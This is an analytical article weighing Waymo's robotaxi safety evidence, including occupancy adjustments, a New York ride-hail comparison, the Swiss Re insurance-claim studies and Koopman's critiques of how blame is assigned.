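Differences in occupancy would skew the comparison even if the roads, cars and drivers matched perfectly. By Koopman's figures, a robotaxi carries an average of 0.5 people and a taxi carries 1.5. If each had 100 crashes, and each person aboard had a 10% chance of injury, the taxi's crashes would injure 15 occupants and the robotaxi's would injure five, although the robotaxi drives no better.

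Neither Waymo nor the Institute corrects for this, but the Institute's data allow a rough estimate of its size. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 31 involved an empty car. Someone was hurt, or may have been, in 6 of those 31 and in 15 of the 33 crashes with people aboard. If every car had been occupied and the second proportion had held throughout, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. The Institute's 81% reduction in injury crashes would then be about 74%. (This estimate is not Koopman's or the Institute's, and it rests on small numbers.)

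The effect of empty cars is much smaller than Koopman's factor of three because he was talking only about occupants. An empty car can still injure people outside it. Waymo has had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65. Waymo says its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Its airbag crashes are as far below the human rate as its injury crashes.

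A pessimistic estimate would combine the occupancy adjustment with both changes to the benchmark, the lower San Francisco rate and no allowance for unreported crashes. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would then be about 41%. That is almost certainly too low, since human drivers do leave injury crashes unreported and the airbag figures indicate a much larger reduction. Still, the estimate shows that the size of the reduction is less certain than Waymo's narrow confidence intervals suggest, though it is hard to doubt that there is a reduction.

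### Ride-hail drivers in New York

*How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, a 2026 report by a transportation research program at Hunter College and the group Open Plans, compared Waymo's record with that of New York's ride-hail drivers. This baseline of professional drivers is closer to the competent commercial driver in Koopman's list of thresholds. The report found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall but 1.5 times the rate of crashes causing death or serious injury.

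Miller (2026) calls that conclusion wrong in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* He points out that the fatal San Francisco crash of January 2025, in which the Waymo was waiting at a red light, makes up a third of the statistical case. Excluding that crash would lower the ratio from 1.5 to 1, but a fair comparison would then also have to exclude crashes that the ride-hail drivers did nothing to cause.

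The larger problem is that the case rests on only three crashes. By the exact Poisson method, three crashes are consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, so the report can't show whether Waymo is better or worse. It also compares driving in different cities. In Waymo's own benchmarks, human drivers in San Francisco have almost four times as many serious crashes per mile as those in Phoenix, so differences between cities can easily outweigh the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

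Waymo agrees that a comparison with taxi or ride-hail drivers could be enlightening, but says no public data on those drivers' crashes and mileage cover enough types of crashes for such a comparison.

### Piper's reply and Koopman's concessions

Kelsey Piper, who wrote The Argument's reply to Zipper and disclosed that her wife works at Google, thinks the sceptics ask the wrong question. She argues that a city only has to decide whether to allow Waymo, not whether robotaxis in general are safe, and that there is plenty of data on Waymo. She grants that none of the measures is perfect, but argues that many of the flaws make Waymo look worse, because people report a minor crash with a Waymo more reliably than one between two human drivers. She answers the objection that robotaxis make mistakes no human would, such as driving into floodwater, by saying that one has to ask how often they do so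 and how often they avoid mistakes a human would make.

Piper's argument is a persuasive answer to doubts about injury crashes, and the Institute's study has since strengthened it. The argument is weaker where Piper expects deaths to follow the same pattern. David Zuby, the Institute's chief research officer, said in Understanding AI's *New data shows Waymo crashes a lot less than human drivers* that many fatal crashes are "just completely bizarre", and that autonomous vehicles may fail in ways that human drivers do not.

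Koopman concedes less than Piper would like. In the "safe enough" essay, he writes that the industry "has made some progress" on a framework for reasonably balanced comparisons, but that the task remains difficult. In his exchange with the reader about school buses, he said that comparing robotaxis with humans is valid but that "the net statistical approach" is not. He has called Waymo's claims overstated, but does not appear to have said publicly by how much, or whether he accepts that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. He also said that even if the claims are true, they do not apply to other companies. Piper agrees, since most of Waymo's rivals have driven too little for anyone to judge them.

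## The claim of far fewer insurance claims

The arguments over Waymo's injury figures are largely about police records, which miss many of the crashes that human drivers have. Insurers keep separate records. Waymo (2022) announced a partnership with Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, and they have since published two studies comparing claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. In the second, from December 2024, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

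### What a liability claim measures

Both studies use third-party liability claims, in which someone not covered by the vehicle's policy seeks payment for injury or damage they say the insured caused. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers*, prefer these claims to police reports because insurers record claims more consistently, and claims cover more of the crashes that matter for safety.

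Claims also involve a judgment about responsibility, since an insurance adjuster decides what percentage of the blame each party bears for a crash. Di Lillo and colleagues assumed that the insured driver had contributed to a crash whenever the claim ended in a payment or was likely to. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance and a co-author of the paper, told Shaban that this is "not a perfect metric", because insurers pay claims for many reasons besides responsibility, but "a very, very good metric".

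Claims largely avoid the problem of empty cars. Drivers can't claim against their own liability policies, so a human driver's own injuries never enter the figures. Not counting the driver, Koopman's average taxi carries no more people than his average robotaxi. Koopman does not make this point, and Swiss Re's human figures come from private cars. However, Waymo's cars record their crashes on camera, which may help the company defeat claims that another insurer would pay because it had only two drivers' conflicting accounts.

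### The two studies

The first study covers 3,868,506 rider-only miles in San Francisco and Phoenix up to August 1, 2023. Waymo had no bodily injury claims. Human drivers living in the same zip codes had 1.11 per million miles, or about 4.3 over that distance.

The second study runs to July 31, 2024, and adds Los Angeles and Austin. It includes the miles from the first study, so it extends that study and is not a separate test.

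| Study | Kind of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 3.9 million miles | Bodily injury | 0 | 4.3 | 100% | 14% to 100% |
| 2023, 3.9 million miles | Property damage | 3 | 12.6 | 76% | 30% to 95% |
| 2024, 25.3 million miles | Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72% to 99% |
| 2024, 25.3 million miles | Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78% to 95% |

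(The intervals apply the exact Poisson method to Waymo's counts and treat the human rate as exactly known. They are not Koopman's.)

A fleet with the human claim rate would have only a 1.4% chance (e⁻⁴·³) of driving the first study's distance without an injury claim. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a single injury claim would have made the result inconclusive. The second study provides much stronger evidence, since Waymo had 72% fewer injury claims even at the low end of its interval.

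Di Lillo and colleagues also reported 93% fewer claims of both kinds over 39 million miles. But a trained specialist sat behind the wheel for nine-tenths of those miles, ready to take over, so that figure is weak evidence about driverless cars.

Both injury claims against Waymo were still open when it announced the second study in *New Swiss Re study* (2024). Neither Waymo nor Swiss Re appears to have reported the outcomes since. The 92% reduction includes both claims, so it would rise to 100% if neither led to a payment. Claims that arrived late would lower it. Di Lillo and colleagues consider late claims less likely for Waymo than for human drivers, because Waymo learns of its collisions promptly, but five more injury claims would bring the reduction down to 73%.

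The human rate is also partly an estimate. Swiss Re knew where its drivers lived but not where they crashed, so it could not leave out freeways, which Waymo mostly avoided. It also had to estimate how far people drove from state traffic counts and vehicle registrations. Di Lillo and colleagues used state averages rather than city ones because the state averages gave a lower human claim rate, and they think including freeways probably lowered it too. A lower human rate makes Waymo's advantage look smaller. The human injury rate would fall within the second study's interval for Waymo only if people drove more than three times as far as Swiss Re estimated.

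Neither study can show whether Waymo prevents deaths. Insurers record what an injury cost, not how severe it was, so a bodily injury claim may be for a sprained neck or a death. The studies also cover far too few miles. At 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 0.3 deaths over 25.3 million miles. The first fatal crash involving a driverless Waymo came after the second study's cutoff, and it would not appear even in a later study if insurers put all the blame on the speeding driver.

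### No update since 2024

Swiss Re does not appear to have published a third study. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, June 2026), a paper on setting insurance rates for robotaxis, still relies on the 2024 study. Waymo has since driven more than ten times as far. If claims had continued at the same rates, Waymo would now have about 21 injury claims against 279 for human drivers, and the confidence interval for the reduction would narrow to 88–95%.

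The age of the data matters more if the software keeps changing. Jang treats each release as an abrupt change in the risk being insured, which is close to Koopman's reason for wanting companies to start counting miles from zero after a major update. But Jang still uses the old miles. When a group has little data, insurers usually take a weighted average of its record and the record of all groups combined, giving the group's own record more weight as it grows. Jang extends this method to software versions, so the estimate for a new version is based largely on earlier versions at first, and more on its own crashes as they accumulate.

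Jang tested the model on 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles. Each city's own record had a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, and combining the cities worked much better than treating each one separately. This seems a more practical way to handle updates than a full reset. Koopman could still object that it credits a new version with its predecessors' driving before anyone knows whether that is justified.

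### Newer cars and trained drivers

The second study directly tests Koopman's complaint that robotaxis are newer than the cars they are compared with. Swiss Re made a separate baseline from cars of model years 2018 to 2021 with automatic emergency braking, lane-keeping assistance and similar systems. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these cars.

By those percentages, the newer cars would have had about 64 property damage claims and 20 injury claims, compared with 78 and 26 for all cars. The age of the cars explains at most about a quarter of the gap between Waymo and human drivers, and perhaps less, because people who own newer cars may also drive more carefully. This is a good answer to Koopman on harm to other people. It doesn't show how much of Waymo's lower injury crash rate comes from newer cars protecting their own drivers, because liability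 claims don't include those injuries.

The first study also covers a group much closer to Koopman's careful and competent driver. Waymo's trained staff, following strict safety guidelines, drove its cars manually for 14.4 million miles to collect data. They had 34% fewer property damage claims than ordinary drivers. They also had 45% fewer injury claims, but they had only about eight such claims, so that difference could be due to chance.

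Waymo's driverless cars did much better than its staff. In the second study they had 0.36 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 2.22 for the staff, and 0.08 injury claims, compared with 0.55. Both rates are about 85% lower. The staff's miles are older and may have been on different roads, and the injury comparison rests on two claims against eight. Still, this is some evidence that Waymo's advantage isn't just a matter of comparing it with drunks and teenagers in old cars. (The comparison combines the two studies and is not Koopman's.)

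### Koopman's case against blame

Koopman does not appear to have commented publicly on either study, but his general arguments about blame apply closely to both. He thinks blame in ordinary crashes serves mainly to decide who pays, which is what liability claims record.

In his "safe enough" essay, Koopman imagines a driver who runs a red light and hits a robotaxi. The robotaxi had detected the other car in time to stop before the intersection but did not stop. If the adjuster blames only the other driver, Waymo pays nothing and the crash never enters Swiss Re's figures. Koopman would count it against the robotaxi as an "unforced error", a crash it could reasonably have avoided. He would ask whether the robotaxi did at least as much to avoid the crash as a skilled defensive driver would have.

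Waymo's model for judging this, NIEON, simulates a sober driver who always watches the road. Koopman considers it simplistic because it covers only how a driver responds once a conflict is visible. A good driver might already have slowed down because of pedestrians all over the street.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study gives an idea of how many crashes are at stake. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of its 64 driverless crashes. Its car was standing still in 28 of the 64, and there was probably little it could have done in most of those. That leaves at least 26 crashes in which a moving Waymo was not mainly to blame, and for which Koopman's question is worth asking. (This count is neither his nor the Institute's.)

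Koopman also objects when a company that is 49% responsible for a crash treats it as entirely the other driver's fault. Swiss Re's method mostly avoids this, because it counts a claim even if Waymo pays only part of the loss. But whether Waymo pays anything can depend on state law. In California and Arizona, a driver who is 51% to blame can recover part of the loss, but in Texas that driver gets nothing, so the figures would leave out Waymo's share.

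The best reply to Koopman is that the crash-rate studies count crashes regardless of fault and still show a lower rate for Waymo than for human drivers. If Waymo were avoiding blame while driving in a way that led others to hit it, its total crash rate should be higher.

But the Institute's results also show why Koopman wants every crash counted. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars only 40% less often, and the confidence interval for the second reduction includes zero. Waymo's advantage seems to be largest in the crashes for which a driver is usually blamed, so counting only those makes Waymo look better than counting every crash does.

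### Who produced the evidence

In his October 2023 presentation, weeks after the first study came out, Koopman said that "press releases overstate company study results" and that current studies had "significant assumptions". He didn't name any study, but his criticism of press releases partly fits these two. Di Lillo and colleagues concluded that Waymo's service was "significantly safer towards other road users", judging by who caused collisions. Waymo (2023) shortened this to "significantly safer than those driven by humans". The 2024 announcement described Waymo as safer than "even the most advanced human-driven vehicles", although the newest cars in the comparison were 2021 models.

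Waymo also said the second study provided "robust evidence" that it had no responsibility in the vast majority of its collisions. Its cars had been in 241 collisions by then, according to Shaban, and had only 11 claims. But many of those collisions were probably too minor for anyone to claim, whoever was at fault. Better support comes from the Institute's researchers, who read the crash reports and judged that the automated vehicle was not the main contributor in 657 of 736 crashes involving Waymo and other companies. A car that is not the main contributor may still bear some responsibility.

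Waymo described the first study as "research led by Swiss Re". Three of its six authors worked for Swiss Re, and the other three, including Gode and Trent Victor, worked for Waymo. Swiss Re supplied the claims data for human drivers, and Waymo supplied its own. The journal *Heliyon* published a version of the paper as *Comparative safety performance of autonomous- and human drivers* (2024). The second study had been submitted to a journal when Waymo announced it.

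Press accounts disagree about how the second study came about. Fortune (2025) says that Waymo commissioned it, while Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* calls it a "non-paid partnership". It isn't clear which is right. Even if no money changed hands, it was a joint project and both partners had an interest in the result. Swiss Re said in 2022 that it wanted to make autonomous vehicles insurable, so it stands to gain if the market grows. It would also lose money if it underestimated the risk, so it has a reason to get the numbers right.

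The Institute's study is a more independent check, although two of its authors, Eric Teoh and David Kidd, had previously worked with Waymo and Swiss Re researchers on a checklist for such studies. The study's crash data are public, so other researchers can repeat the work and dispute individual judgments. Nobody outside Waymo and Swiss Re appears to have published a similar check of the insurance claims.
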